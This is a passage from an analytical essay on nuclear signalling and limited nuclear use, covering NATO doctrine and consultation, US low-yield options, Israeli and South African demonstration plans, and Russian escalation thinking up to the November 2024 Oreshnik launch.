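- use on the battlefield for military effect, if conventional forces could not hold;
- strikes outside the combat zone, including on the territory of Warsaw Pact countries.

The drafters weighed such strikes against the risk of retaliation on NATO countries. They also wrote that the enemy had to be convinced that NATO was ready to continue. TASS had an interest in making NATO look aggressive, but its account of the strikes' purpose agrees with Jeffrey Michaels's archival study *No Annihilation Without Representation* (2022), which describes initial use under the guidelines as mainly a way to signal resolve.

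That wording hid a disagreement. Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, a paper for the German Council on Foreign Relations, writes that most of the American military wanted nuclear weapons to change the situation on the battlefield, while most Europeans wanted them to change the attacker's calculation of risk. The strategist Colin Gray described the same split in the 1970s. Americans saw the weapons as a way to reverse a losing battle, while Europeans saw them above all as a near-guarantee that a war would spread, which was supposed to prevent it from starting.

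In British files, Schmid found a record of a June 1969 conversation about battlefield use. General Desmond Fitzpatrick, who commanded the British army in Germany, told the British ambassador to NATO that he might need to fire about 60 nuclear weapons in the first 30 hours of a war. They would have fallen around Bremen, Hanover and Paderborn, in West Germany, the country he was defending. Nobody under attack on that scale would have understood it as a signal. Fitzpatrick remarked that the Germans would not like it. Because he was British, his view suggests that the disagreement over battlefield use was partly between soldiers and politicians, and not only between Americans and Europeans.

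The allies also disagreed about where the weapons should fall. According to Kamp, the United States preferred targets in Eastern Europe and even in NATO countries, and wanted to spare Soviet territory for as long as possible to avoid retaliation on its own. The Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union itself, because they feared that the superpowers would fight on European soil and escape largely unharmed. Michaels writes that under the 1967 strategy, limited strikes would be confined to the sea or to NATO and non-Soviet Warsaw Pact territory. This made a violent Soviet reply less likely, but it also weakened the signal, because the strikes were meant to frighten leaders in Moscow but would have done their damage in Poland or East Germany.

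### Why a shot over empty sea or land lost favour

By the time NATO revised its guidelines in the 1980s, opinion had turned against exploding a nuclear weapon over an uninhabited area as a warning. According to Kamp, the allies concluded in those discussions that the weapon had to damage the attacker for him to take the warning seriously, since he might read a harmless explosion as a lack of determination. Such an explosion would otherwise suit an alliance, because it kills few people, no member has to accept it on its own territory, and the enemy has less to avenge.

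A harmless nuclear demonstration can look timid, and this problem is worse for an alliance than for a single state. Fourteen governments can approve a harmless shot easily, but they could do so even if they were irresolute. An opponent who knows how NATO decides could therefore reasonably take an explosion over the Baltic as the most that its members could agree on. He would learn more about their resolve if they agreed to hit a Soviet airfield.

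A damaging strike also gives the victim a reason to hit back. NATO's planners had no evidence on whether retaliation was the more likely reaction, and Kamp cites none. They preferred a damaging strike because they expected Soviet leaders to respect damage more than restraint.

### The 1986 guidelines and the second strike

The 1969 guidelines covered only initial use. If the enemy ignored the first explosion, NATO would have to decide whether to fire again, at what, and how to avoid general nuclear war. Kamp writes that agreement on this was even harder to reach, and it took the alliance until the mid-1980s to produce the General Political Guidelines.

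Ministers dealt with the guidelines at a Nuclear Planning Group meeting in Gleneagles, Scotland, on 21 and 22 October 1986 (NATO, 1986). The text was secret. Gavin Strang, a British member of parliament, asked whether it provided for single "demonstration" strikes to signal an intention to escalate. The minister, John Stanley, replied only that the guidelines would "codify and consolidate" existing doctrine and reinforce political control (Hansard, 1986). The Los Angeles Times (1986) was likewise told that the redraft, the first since 1969, reflected changes in weapons' capabilities, not a shift in policy.

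Kamp considers them more important. In his view, they settled the old dispute mainly in the Europeans' favour by treating nuclear use as a political signal and rejecting the large numbers that the American military preferred. Both accounts can be right if the 1969 guidelines already tended towards the European view and the new ones extended the signalling purpose to later strikes.

But giving the second strike a political purpose does not settle when NATO should stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that each limited strike has a 40 per cent chance of making the enemy halt and a 20 per cent chance of starting general war, and that otherwise the fighting continues. If NATO strikes only once, the chance of general war is 20 per cent. If it keeps striking until the enemy halts or general war begins, the chance that the enemy halts rises to 67 per cent, but the chance of general war rises to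 33 per cent. An ally might accept a single strike but refuse to keep repeating it. Yet the 1969 guidelines depended on the enemy believing that NATO would continue, and the first explosion would impress him less if he suspected that NATO had agreed on nothing beyond it. French doctrine gives the president a clear rule, which is to strike once and then use the strategic forces. NATO kept more options open, but its members would have had to agree on one of them during a nuclear war.

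### Who would have given the order

In 1954 Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, offered the allies the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". He had noticed that when Dulles spoke of retaliating by means and at places "of our own choosing", it was unclear whom "our" included. The allies found it much harder to agree on a consultation procedure than on the slogan, and Michaels traces their attempts through the archives.

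In the Athens Guidelines of May 1962, the allies distinguished three situations. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be very little chance to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, they anticipated consultation. If it made a smaller attack that conventional forces could not hold, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be subject to prior consultation in the council. The allies therefore made their firmest promise of consultation for the kind of war in which a limited signal made most sense. But they did not specify how they would consult or whether the council would have to agree.

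The United States would not accept an allied veto over nuclear strikes, because it would have made approval too uncertain. If fourteen governments each had a veto, and each was 95 per cent likely to approve a strike independently of the others, they would all approve less than half the time, and the Soviet Union could have worked this out. In 1968 the allies agreed instead to give "special weight" to the countries most directly affected, while leaving the decision to the nuclear power. The affected countries were those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied or manned the aircraft, missiles or guns.

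A request to use nuclear weapons would normally come from a senior NATO commander. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's top commander in Europe, told the US Senate in 1982 that he would first send an early notification to get political leaders thinking about it, then a warning that a request was coming, and then the request itself. The request would go at once to NATO headquarters, the defence ministers of all the members, and the two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain. Governments would give their views if time allowed, and the nuclear powers would then decide and tell the other members.

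Rogers made the process sound orderly, but others differed on the details, which the United States had worked to keep unsettled. In 1968 Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary general, sent members a questionnaire that asked who would make the final decision and who could start the process. Only the United States chose not to answer. Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, explained to Brosio that detailed procedures would threaten to paralyse the decision and might tempt the Soviets to test the alliance. American officials also feared that an enemy could hold up the decision by destroying the one channel it depended on. Donald Rumsfeld, as ambassador to NATO, said more bluntly in 1974 that the objective of consultation was not a collective view.

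Some allies were also wary of responsibility. In the 1950s some in the Danish government worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would press the government to say no. West Germany wanted a say over weapons used on its soil but also wanted a quick decision, because a late one would probably mean more destruction deep inside the country. Michaels concludes that governments left the process vague to protect the alliance's unity in peacetime, and that the process would probably have been chaotic in a war.

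Exercises gave some idea of how chaotic requests for nuclear use could be. In a 1975 exercise, a request went to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, which discussed the Military Committee's views and sent its own to the secretary general, who passed them to the nuclear powers. American officials worried about how long the messages took. In a 1968 exercise, a participant saw staff officers wording requests to make the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve them. This is an odd way to begin an act with a political purpose, because a government that waits for a desperate request will send its signal when the opponent is winning and has the least reason to stop.

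NATO also had trouble deciding what to tell the enemy. A study that began in 1974 considered sending an ultimatum before the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a message between the decision and the explosion explaining that the strike was limited. Either might have prompted the Soviet Union to strike first. A public message would show the world that NATO was acting as a last resort, but it could set off protests and make it harder to offer Moscow a face-saving way out. A secret message would avoid both problems. Nearly a decade later, the alliance still had no formal procedure for these messages.

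Soviet intelligence knew NATO's consultation procedure fairly well. In early 1983 the KGB told its main foreign stations to look for signs of nuclear consultations, because Moscow considered them a stage in preparing an attack on the Soviet Union. Moscow might therefore have mistaken a NATO discussion about whether to send a small signal for preparations for a large strike.

### Haig, Weinberger and the demonstration shot

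The confusion became public in November 1981, when large crowds in Western Europe were already protesting against new American missiles. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that NATO had contingency plans to fire a demonstrative nuclear weapon to show the other side that it was exceeding the limits of toleration. The next day Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told another committee that he knew of nothing like this in any plan. He said that someone had suggested it in the 1960s but the alliance had not adopted it. A few days later, President Reagan told reporters that there seemed to be some confusion about whether the option was still part of NATO strategy, and that he had not yet had an answer.

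Haig was right about the strategy, since demonstrative use was on the list that ministers had adopted in 1967. Weinberger may have been right about the plans, because an option can be on a list without anyone having chosen a target and a weapon or written the orders. The dispute itself weakened the option as a signal. A warning shot is meant to convey something definite about the government that fires it, and the two cabinet members most concerned with its meaning could not agree on whether the option existed. NATO wanted opponents to be unsure which response they would face, but it had less to gain from showing them that its leading member was also unsure.

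### Smaller options for American presidents

The main American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), gave presidents no small attacks to choose from. It had five options, and in the early 1970s the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, which came from a review ordered by the Nixon administration. Regional commanders had contingency plans for limited use, but no national policy set out what those plans were supposed to achieve.

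Schmid quotes Nixon telling the National Security Council in February 1969 that flexible response was "baloney" and that the nuclear umbrella was no longer there. Kissinger wrote the following year that the United States had no rational doctrine for using its 7,000 tactical weapons in Europe. A president with only the SIOP faced the same choice as under massive retaliation.

The working group proposed four classes of attack. Major options would be massive strikes on the Soviet Union or China. Selected options would be moderate, prepared attacks on one region or type of target. Limited options would be smaller and suited to unforeseen circumstances, and regional options would use the nuclear forces already in the area. For all but the major options, planners would choose targets to serve a political aim in a particular crisis, whereas they had previously started from the targets.

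The group called the underlying idea "control of escalation." The United States would show restraint while trying to convince the opponent's leaders that continuing would bring greater losses than they were willing to bear. It would hold back attacks on the targets they valued most, so that they still had something to lose. It would also spare their command posts, radars and communications, so that they could see what kind of attack it was, restrain their forces and negotiate. The group acknowledged that the concept might fail if the opponent would accept any loss or could not pause to think, so the group left the president free not to try it.

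James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, turned these proposals into a policy often called the Schlesinger doctrine. He announced it in January 1974, and a week later Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which required planners to prepare limited options that would communicate a determination to resist aggression and a desire to exercise restraint. A revised SIOP followed in 1976.

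It was hard to judge how large a limited option should be. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Wizards of Armageddon* how Kissinger asked the military for a limited nuclear response to a Soviet invasion of Iran. The officers proposed using nearly 200 weapons on targets in the southern Soviet Union, and Kissinger asked whether they were out of their minds. Their second plan used a nuclear mine and two other weapons to block the invasion routes. He thought this was so small that Soviet leaders would take the president for a coward. A number in between would presumably have satisfied him, but he was guessing how Soviet leaders would see it.

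Critics objected that smaller options would make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons, as Powell's model also suggests. The change did not end the quarrel with the allies. Schmid reports that Schlesinger criticised the Europeans for wanting to use nuclear weapons too quickly and for not knowing how to fight a small nuclear war.

### The W76-2

The same argument returned in 2018, when the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review proposed a low-yield warhead for the Trident missiles on American submarines. The new warhead, the W76-2, is a modified version of the existing W76. Outside analysts put its yield at roughly five to eight kilotons, compared with about 90 or 100 for the original. The Pentagon announced in February 2020 that the navy had deployed the W76-2.

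Supporters of the low-yield Trident warhead feared that Russia might fire a few small nuclear weapons in a losing war and expect the United States to back down, because most American weapons were too powerful for a proportionate reply. The United States already had low-yield bombs and air-launched cruise missiles, but defences might stop the aircraft or the missiles. A Trident would arrive within about half an hour and almost certainly get through. It also needs no base in an allied country, so the president would not depend on a host government that might object. The Heritage Foundation (2025) still warns that Russia, China and North Korea could exploit an advantage in low-yield, regional-range weapons.

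Opponents replied that the older weapons were enough to show Russia that the United States could respond in kind. Their most serious objection was that Russian radar operators could not tell a low-yield Trident from the high-yield ones that submarines also carry. As with a French warning launched from a submarine, the operators might take the missile for the first of many, and the launch could give away the submarine's position.

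Defenders of the W76-2 warhead answer that a single missile could not disarm Russia, so its leaders would have good reason to wait for the explosion before responding. This is sensible, but it assumes that they would stay calm in a war that had already gone nuclear. The warhead helps if Russia doubts that the United States has a suitable weapon, but it changes little if Russia doubts that an American president would risk the loss of an American city to defend an ally. Joe Biden called the weapon a bad idea when he was a candidate, but his administration kept it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

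### Kamp's case for a new strategy

NATO announced in 1999 that it had ended its standing peacetime nuclear plans, and Kamp argues that it has had no agreed nuclear strategy since. Its last public review devoted to the subject, in 2012, did not cover the purpose of nuclear use, the criteria for it or the rules of consultation. When Russian nuclear use in Ukraine seemed possible in 2022, Washington prepared its own response, but Kamp thinks NATO did not seriously consider how it would respond. Lübkemeier presumes that limited nuclear use for signalling is still part of NATO strategy, and points to the modernisation of the alliance's nuclear forces. Kamp would say that modern weapons and updated military plans do not show that the allies agree on what the weapons are for.

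He makes nine proposals. NATO should direct its strategy mainly against Russia, and it no longer needs to plan for early nuclear use. The Soviet army might have overrun West Germany in days, but Russia could at most seize part of a Baltic state, which NATO could retake with conventional forces. This should leave time to consult, first with the countries that host American weapons or provide aircraft, and with France. The nuclear powers would keep the final decision.

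Kamp would also bring back exercises in which politicians rehearse the decision on nuclear use, as they did in the Cold War. NATO's present nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, covers only the technical side, such as loading bombs onto aircraft. He wants a general to run nuclear planning at NATO's military headquarters again, a job now held by a colonel, and he wants governments to explain nuclear deterrence openly to their voters.

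He would keep the option of first use so that any attack carries a nuclear risk. But he also predicts that NATO would probably consider nuclear weapons only if Russia had used them or was about to. An opponent who reads both will not give much weight to the threat of first use.

Kamp considers the old argument about the purpose of nuclear use largely settled. In his view, NATO would use a nuclear weapon to show that it was willing to defend itself and to persuade the attacker to stop. He rejects a purely symbolic explosion over an uninhabited area because it could look irresolute, and concludes that the targets should be mainly in Russia, with a few possibly in Belarus. The Europeans held this position during the Cold War, but the Americans resisted it because a strike on Soviet soil was the most likely to provoke a strike on the United States. The Americans would now have to accept that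 risk under a president who, Kamp notes, has repeatedly cast doubt on his commitment to Europe's nuclear protection.

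## Demonstrations and limited strikes in Israeli, South African and Russian planning

NATO's planners lost interest in a harmless nuclear explosion because an opponent might take it for weakness. But a state that keeps its nuclear weapons secret might set one off to prove that it has them. Israel had plans to do this in 1967, and South Africa had them from 1978. Nobody doubts that Russia has nuclear weapons, and Russian officers have written mainly about strikes that do a measured amount of harm, although they also discuss an explosion in an empty place. In November 2024 Russia tried something between the two when it fired the Oreshnik missile, without a nuclear warhead, at a Ukrainian factory.

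### Israel's plan of 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert and demanded that United Nations troops leave the border. Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov, the Israeli army's liaison to the nuclear project, hurried home from California. He learned that engineers were working around the clock to make Israel's first nuclear device usable, according to the historian Avner Cohen's notes to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Yitzhak "Ya’tza" Ya’akov*. The device was an experimental assembly that no aircraft could have dropped. Yaakov drafted an order, code-named Shimshon (Samson), to explode it on a mountain in the eastern Sinai.

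Two helicopters would carry a small team of soldiers and scientists to a site about 20 kilometres from a large Egyptian base at Abu Ageila, while paratroopers drew the Egyptians away. The scientists would join the nuclear core to its explosive shell, run wires to a command post in a canyon about 1.5 kilometres away, and wait for an order from the prime minister and the chief of staff. Yaakov doubted he would survive the blast.

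Ya’akov told Cohen (1999), in *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen*, that the explosion was meant to create a situation that would make the Egyptians stop or the great powers step in, not to kill Egyptians. The planners discussed acting if the Egyptians fired missiles at Israel or advanced to around Ashdod, a coastal city well inside the country, but they left the decision to the prime minister. Israel had not told Egypt about the device or the threshold for using it, so the plan could have interrupted an Egyptian advance but not deterred one.

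Yaakov also recalled that Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, signed the order with hardly a question, having just returned from a brief medical absence and seeming unable to concentrate. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, so the planners no longer needed a demonstration. After the war Yaakov proposed a test anyway. Tzvi Tzur, who by then oversaw the nuclear project, never brought the idea up for discussion, and later said that a demonstration would have destroyed what Israel already had.

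Most of the detail comes from Yaakov, speaking 32 years later. He had already written a novel based on these events, and when Cohen asked about the order, he said he had remembered more while writing it. He first dated his return to Israel to 29 May, then to the middle of the month, and Cohen settled on about the 20th. Yaakov also admitted that parts of his story were conjecture.

Other testimony supports the outline. Elie Geisler, a former soldier with radiation-safety training, told Cohen that the head of the nuclear administration had put him in charge of guarding a radioactive "package" in late May. Tzur confirmed that the army studied the option and told a commando officer, Dov Tamari, to prepare to move an "object", but he also said that nobody thought of doing it. The Jerusalem Post agrees with him, describing an idea that lasted 24 hours and never reached the prime minister. That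 plays down the plan too much if Yaakov and Tamari were on alert on the morning of 5 June, as Yaakov said. Cohen also notes that Prime Minister Eshkol hinted at the nuclear activity to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'* notes that not all scholars accept Cohen's view that Israel might have detonated the device. There is good evidence that Israel rushed to finish a device and that officers planned a demonstration, but poor evidence on whether any prime minister would have ordered it.

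### Dayan's proposal in 1973

Six years later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur and broke through on both fronts within a day. On the afternoon of 7 October, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan returned from the front talking of the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel. The official minutes of his meeting with Prime Minister Golda Meir end at about 4:20. According to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu*, Dayan then suggested, standing by the door, that she let the head of the nuclear agency start preparing a demonstration, which would save half a day if Israel came to need one. Two other ministers, Yigal Allon and Yisrael Galili, objected, and Meir turned him down.

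Azaryahu was not at the meeting. He was Galili's aide, and Galili told him about it straight afterwards. He recorded this account in 2008, when he was about 90, and could not name the day of the meeting. Cohen (2013), in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, says that he worked out the date of 7 October himself, and that the minutes contradict Azaryahu on some lesser points. Cohen had placed the meeting on 9 October in an earlier book. Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, explains that the difference matters because Israel's counter-attack in the Sinai failed between those two dates. If Dayan spoke on the 7th, he proposed preparing a nuclear signal before the army had tried to counter-attack.

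Raz cites an unpublished 1995 interview in which Azaryahu had already said that Dayan wanted to warn the Arabs by "threats or a test explosion or the like". Raz also cites Haim Bar-Lev, who commanded the southern front and wrote that Meir had told him about Dayan's report that Sunday. According to Bar-Lev, Dayan wanted to withdraw and, if this did not help, to use unconventional means. Bar-Lev's account is also second-hand, but it came through Meir, not Galili, so it is a check on Azaryahu's. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, judged it likely that Dayan made the proposal and that the others rebuffed it. Cohen co-wrote the study, so it is not independent confirmation.

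Nobody knows what Dayan wanted to explode, or where. Cohen thinks an underground test would have taken too long to set up and would not have impressed the Arabs enough, and that Dayan probably had in mind a burst high over empty desert. People in Cairo and Damascus could have seen it if it was set off shortly after dark. Cohen also thinks the explosion would have made Israel look weak and almost defeated.

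Egypt's war aims raise a further objection. Meir and Dayan told each other on 7 October that the Arabs meant to conquer Israel, but Colby and colleagues describe President Sadat's aim as a limited war to restore Egypt's prestige and force a negotiation. Israel would have been using a nuclear detonation over the desert to warn him to give up a conquest he was not attempting. He could have complied by staying where he was, and Israel might then have wrongly concluded that the signal had worked, or fired again because his army was still across the canal.

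Colby and colleagues found no basis for the claim of blackmail in an often-told story, in which Meir armed the weapons and Israel used this to force Washington to send supplies. Their only American witness to any alert was William Quandt, a White House official, who remembered an intelligence report that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. The then defence secretary recalled no such report, and the researchers found none in the archives. They still believed Quandt, but concluded that the Israelis were only taking precautions and that the report had no significant effect on American decisions.

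Raz thinks Quandt mixed up his dates. On 17 October an American satellite spotted Soviet Scud missiles in the Nile Delta, and the Israelis feared they had nuclear warheads. Yuval Ne'eman, who handled strategic communications with Washington for Dayan, later said that the chief of staff had ordered a Jericho battery to deploy without camouflage, so that Soviet satellites would see it and Moscow would tell Sadat. If Ne'eman was right, this was the only nuclear signal Israel deliberately sent in the war. It responded to a specific act by the other side and left the Egyptians to guess what the missiles carried. There is no good evidence of how Moscow or Cairo interpreted it.

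Colby and colleagues conclude more broadly that a nuclear signal adds little when other governments already know about the weapons and roughly when their owner would use them. This is a serious objection to any demonstration meant to reveal a secret arsenal, because other governments often know about the arsenal before a crisis begins. A demonstration could still show resolve, though it might also make the state look timid.

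### South Africa's three phases

South Africa adopted a written plan for revealing its weapons step by step. Its white minority government was fighting in Angola against forces with Cuban troops and Soviet arms, and feared that Moscow would send more than its army could handle. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a strategy that the head of government approved in April 1978:

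1. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If South African territory came under threat, it would consider telling certain powers, such as the United States, in secret.
3. If they did not intervene to remove the threat, it would consider announcing the weapons publicly or exploding one underground.

The Federation of American Scientists carries an account that adds an explosion above ground in case the underground test convinced nobody.

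The intended audience was in Washington. Officials interviewed for *Apartheid and Aggression* confirmed that the government meant to threaten a test to draw in Western help, a strategy that the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "catalytic" posture. Jeremy Shearar, a former ambassador to the United Nations, said the thinking was that the West would pledge support to South Africa to prevent a test. Pretoria's threat to embarrass the Americans with a test was far easier to believe than a threat to bomb the Cubans would have been.

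This also kept the technical demands low, because the government needed only one crude device that worked, and its yield hardly mattered. It had a device by 1978 and enough enriched uranium for a test in late 1979. According to the officials, it could have carried out a test within a few days from then on.

But the Americans could also prevent a test by putting pressure on South Africa, and they had already done so. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Soviet satellite discovered a test site in the Kalahari desert on 30 July 1977. Moscow told Washington, both protested, and South Africa sealed the shafts and left. The episode showed that the great powers cared a good deal about a South African test but could stop one without helping South Africa.

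Suppose, with invented figures, that a test would harm Washington's interests by 20 units and rescuing South Africa would harm them by 15. If these were the only choices, Washington would send help. But suppose it could also apply pressure, which would do 5 units of harm and have an 80 per cent chance of preventing the test. The expected harm would then be 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9, so Washington would choose pressure. In this example, the South African plan works only if pressure has less than an even chance of succeeding. A government with enemy tanks approaching might well ignore pressure that it gave in to in 1977, so the plan was not absurd, and it became more likely to work as South Africa grew more desperate.

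It is unclear what would have triggered the plan. Several former officials thought that Cuban or Angolan troops entering Namibia, which South Africa then ruled, would have been enough. Armscor, the state arms company, reportedly expanded the plan in the mid-1980s into a document of 30 to 40 pages with criteria for moving from each phase to the next. If so, South Africa had worked out its thresholds in more detail than most nuclear states, but kept them secret.

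Stumpf says that the strategy never went beyond the first phase. But in 1987 or 1988, with Cuban troops massing near Namibia, Armscor reopened the Kalahari site and put up a large shed over a shaft. Stumpf describes this as maintenance, because phase three still included a test. The Federation of American Scientists' account follows the scholar Mitchell Reiss, who saw the work as a signal to Washington and Moscow. Around that time the foreign minister, Pik Botha, told reporters that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon if it wanted to. In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed on Cuban withdrawal and Namibian independence.

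According to the same account, the nuclear signal helped bring this about. The timing fits, but the three governments had already reached a ceasefire in August, and all were tired of an expensive war. Nobody has produced evidence that an American or Soviet official changed position because of the shed.

South Africa's leaders also may not have taken the plan very seriously. One person familiar with the programme believed that officials had invented the strategy afterwards to make haphazard decisions look orderly. Stumpf insists that the government never intended to use the weapons in battle, but Armscor officials said in 1995 that they had made Luanda, the Angolan capital, a target in case peace talks failed. Stumpf was an insider defending a programme that his government had just given up, so his version may be unreliable, but the interviews support his main point, that the bombs were meant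 above all to bring in the Americans.

### Russian ideas about measured damage

Russia has no powerful ally to call on, so its planners focus on influencing the opponent. In 1999, the year NATO bombed Yugoslavia, three Russian officers, Levshin, Nedelin and Sosnovsky, published an article in the military journal *Voennaya Mysl* on using nuclear weapons to "de-escalate" a war. They proposed an escalation ladder that began with a single nuclear strike on an empty stretch of land or sea, or on a minor military target with few or no troops. Strikes on transport links came next, then strikes on troops in the field, and finally a massed strike.

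The Russian term for the amount of harm is *zadannyi ushcherb*, usually translated as "set", "tailored" or "calibrated" damage. Russia's 2000 military doctrine required nuclear forces that could inflict such damage on any aggressor. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014 that the aggressor must judge the damage to be greater than its expected gain. Unlike in massive retaliation, the damage should not be much greater.

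The range of damage that would make an opponent stop fighting without provoking massive retaliation can be narrow. If he expects to gain 10 by fighting on and thinks a further strike is 50 per cent likely, the threatened strike must inflict a loss of more than 20 to deter him. If he would retaliate massively after losing 30, Russian planners have to choose a level of damage between 20 and 30 without knowing either limit. If they overestimate what he expects to gain, they may put the lower limit at 30 and provoke massive retaliation while trying to end the war.

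Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds surveyed this literature in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, a 2020 CNA study. They found that Russian strategists had come to rely more on conventional weapons for the early steps. Russia would first show its readiness through deployments, exercises or weapon tests, then make single or grouped conventional strikes on important targets, and turn to limited nuclear use later, in a large war that was going badly. Long-range conventional missiles, which Russia lacked in 1999, made this sequence possible.

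The most specific evidence comes from 29 secret military files, dated 2008 to 2014, which the Financial Times reported on in February 2024. They included war-game scenarios and training slides for naval officers. According to the newspaper, one presentation listed thresholds for using smaller nuclear weapons, including the loss of 20 per cent of Russia's ballistic missile submarines, 30 per cent of its nuclear-powered attack submarines, or three or more cruisers. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he strongly doubted the files were authentic.

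In August 2024 the Financial Times reported that the same files described a "demonstration strike", a nuclear explosion in a remote area during a period of immediate threat, before any fighting had begun. It was meant to show that the weapons were ready and that Russia intended to use them. Russia has never publicly adopted this option. In May 2024 the analyst Dmitry Suslov, a member of a body that advises on Russian foreign policy, openly recommended a demonstrative explosion, arguing that people would see the mushroom cloud live on television. President Putin did not take up the suggestion.

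If the files are genuine, they show what the navy taught some of its officers more than ten years ago. Percentages help a staff officer know when to ask for a decision, but they are nearly useless as a warning to an enemy. If Russia had ten missile submarines, an enemy who sank a second one could cross the 20 per cent threshold without knowing it, much as India could cross Pakistan's threshold for military losses.

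### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

American officials began calling this strategy "escalate to de-escalate" in about 2015. The United States proposed a low-yield Trident warhead in 2018 because it feared such a strategy. In the version that most alarmed Western planners, Russia would seize territory, for instance in the Baltic states, then fire one or two nuclear weapons and dare NATO to keep fighting.

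Olga Oliker and Andrey Baklitskiy answered in War on the Rocks that the warhead was a dangerous solution to a problem that did not exist. Russia's public doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only if the state's existence was at stake, and they saw no good evidence of a secret doctrine with a lower threshold. The two sides also disagreed about Russia's exercises. Sokov had written that all the large ones from 2000 on simulated limited nuclear strikes, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2018 that no known theatre-level exercise had included one for about a decade.

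Part of the disagreement is about what the phrase means. A 2003 Defence Ministry paper defined the de-escalation of aggression as forcing an enemy to stop by threatening or carrying out conventional or nuclear strikes of varying intensity. The 2020 doctrine says that nuclear deterrence should prevent a conflict from escalating and end it on terms acceptable to Russia. These texts and the officers' articles are strong evidence that Russians think about limited nuclear use as a signal. But the texts mostly describe a Russia that is losing to a stronger coalition, not a plan to seize territory and then frighten others into accepting it.

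The leaked files fit this defensive reading, though their thresholds are lower than Oliker and Baklitskiy would have expected. Russia's conduct suggests that its real threshold is higher than the files indicate. In November 2022 its army abandoned the city of Kherson, six weeks after Putin had declared the region part of Russia, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. This does not show that it never would, since the army withdrew in good order and the regime was in no danger. In the Baltic scenario, a president who had planned a quick conventional war could still turn to a nuclear strike if the war went badly, even if Russian doctrine did not call for one.

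### November 2024, step by step

Russia's first use of the Oreshnik is the best recent case of a limited signalling response, because each step took place in public within ten weeks.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Putin says that NATO countries would be at war with Russia if they let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia |
| 25 September | Putin announces changes to the nuclear doctrine |
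| 17 November | American newspapers report that President Biden has allowed such strikes |
| 19 November | Ukraine fires American ATACMS missiles at an arsenal in the Bryansk region, and Putin signs the new doctrine |
| 20 November | Ukraine fires British Storm Shadow missiles into the Kursk region |
| 21 November | Russia notifies Washington and fires an Oreshnik at a factory in Dnipro |
| 23 and 25 November | Ukraine fires ATACMS into the Kursk region again |

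The threshold was fairly clear. Putin had named the act that would cross it, and he had attributed it to the West in advance by arguing that Ukraine could not aim these missiles without Western satellites and personnel. Detection was easy because missile wreckage carries serial numbers and American officials did little to hide what had happened. Putin did not specify his response, saying only that Russia would take "appropriate decisions". He had announced the changes to the doctrine in September, so when he signed them on the day of the first strike, mainly the timing was new.

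The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile, which the Pentagon said was based on an older Russian design, the RS-26. Its several warheads fell on a plant that had built missiles in Soviet times. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that the warheads carried no explosives, and the damage was small for such an expensive weapon. Russia had hit the same factory with ordinary cruise missiles before and could have done so again, so its choice of the Oreshnik was itself the signal.

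Russia notified Washington about 30 minutes before the launch, through a nuclear risk-reduction channel. Radar operators cannot see what kind of warhead a missile carries, so the notice made them much less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. It also removed most of the shared danger that Schelling's version of a signal depends on. Russia evidently preferred sending a clear message to risking an accident, so it had to rely on what the launch revealed about its resolve.

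Putin explained the launch on television that evening, though such broadcasts are evidence only of the message he wanted to send. He said it was a response to the American and British missiles, and claimed a right to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia. He also called it a combat test and promised to warn civilians before later strikes. Calling the launch both retaliation and a test mixed two messages, because a government can stop retaliation by changing its conduct but cannot stop a weapons test that way.

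### What Western governments did next

If Putin's aim was to stop the strikes, he failed. Ukraine fired ATACMS again two days later, and the White House soon publicly confirmed that it had changed its rules. The French foreign minister said that Ukraine could fire French missiles into Russia in self-defence. On 11 December Ukraine hit an airfield at Taganrog with ATACMS. The Russian Defence Ministry promised a response, and American officials warned that a second Oreshnik might come within days. Instead, Russia attacked Ukraine's power system with a large salvo of missiles and drones of the kind it had been using for years.

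The launch may have deterred Western governments from taking the next step, even if it failed, in Schelling's terms, to compel them. Germany kept refusing to send its Taurus missile, which has a longer range than the Storm Shadow, and the United States sent nothing with a longer range than ATACMS. But Chancellor Scholz had been refusing to send Taurus for more than a year before anyone outside Russia had heard of the Oreshnik. The September warning is more likely to have had some influence, since Biden and the British prime minister met the day after it and announced no permission for another two months. Biden had hesitated for most of the war, though, and officials said he finally changed his mind because North Korean troops had arrived to fight for Russia.

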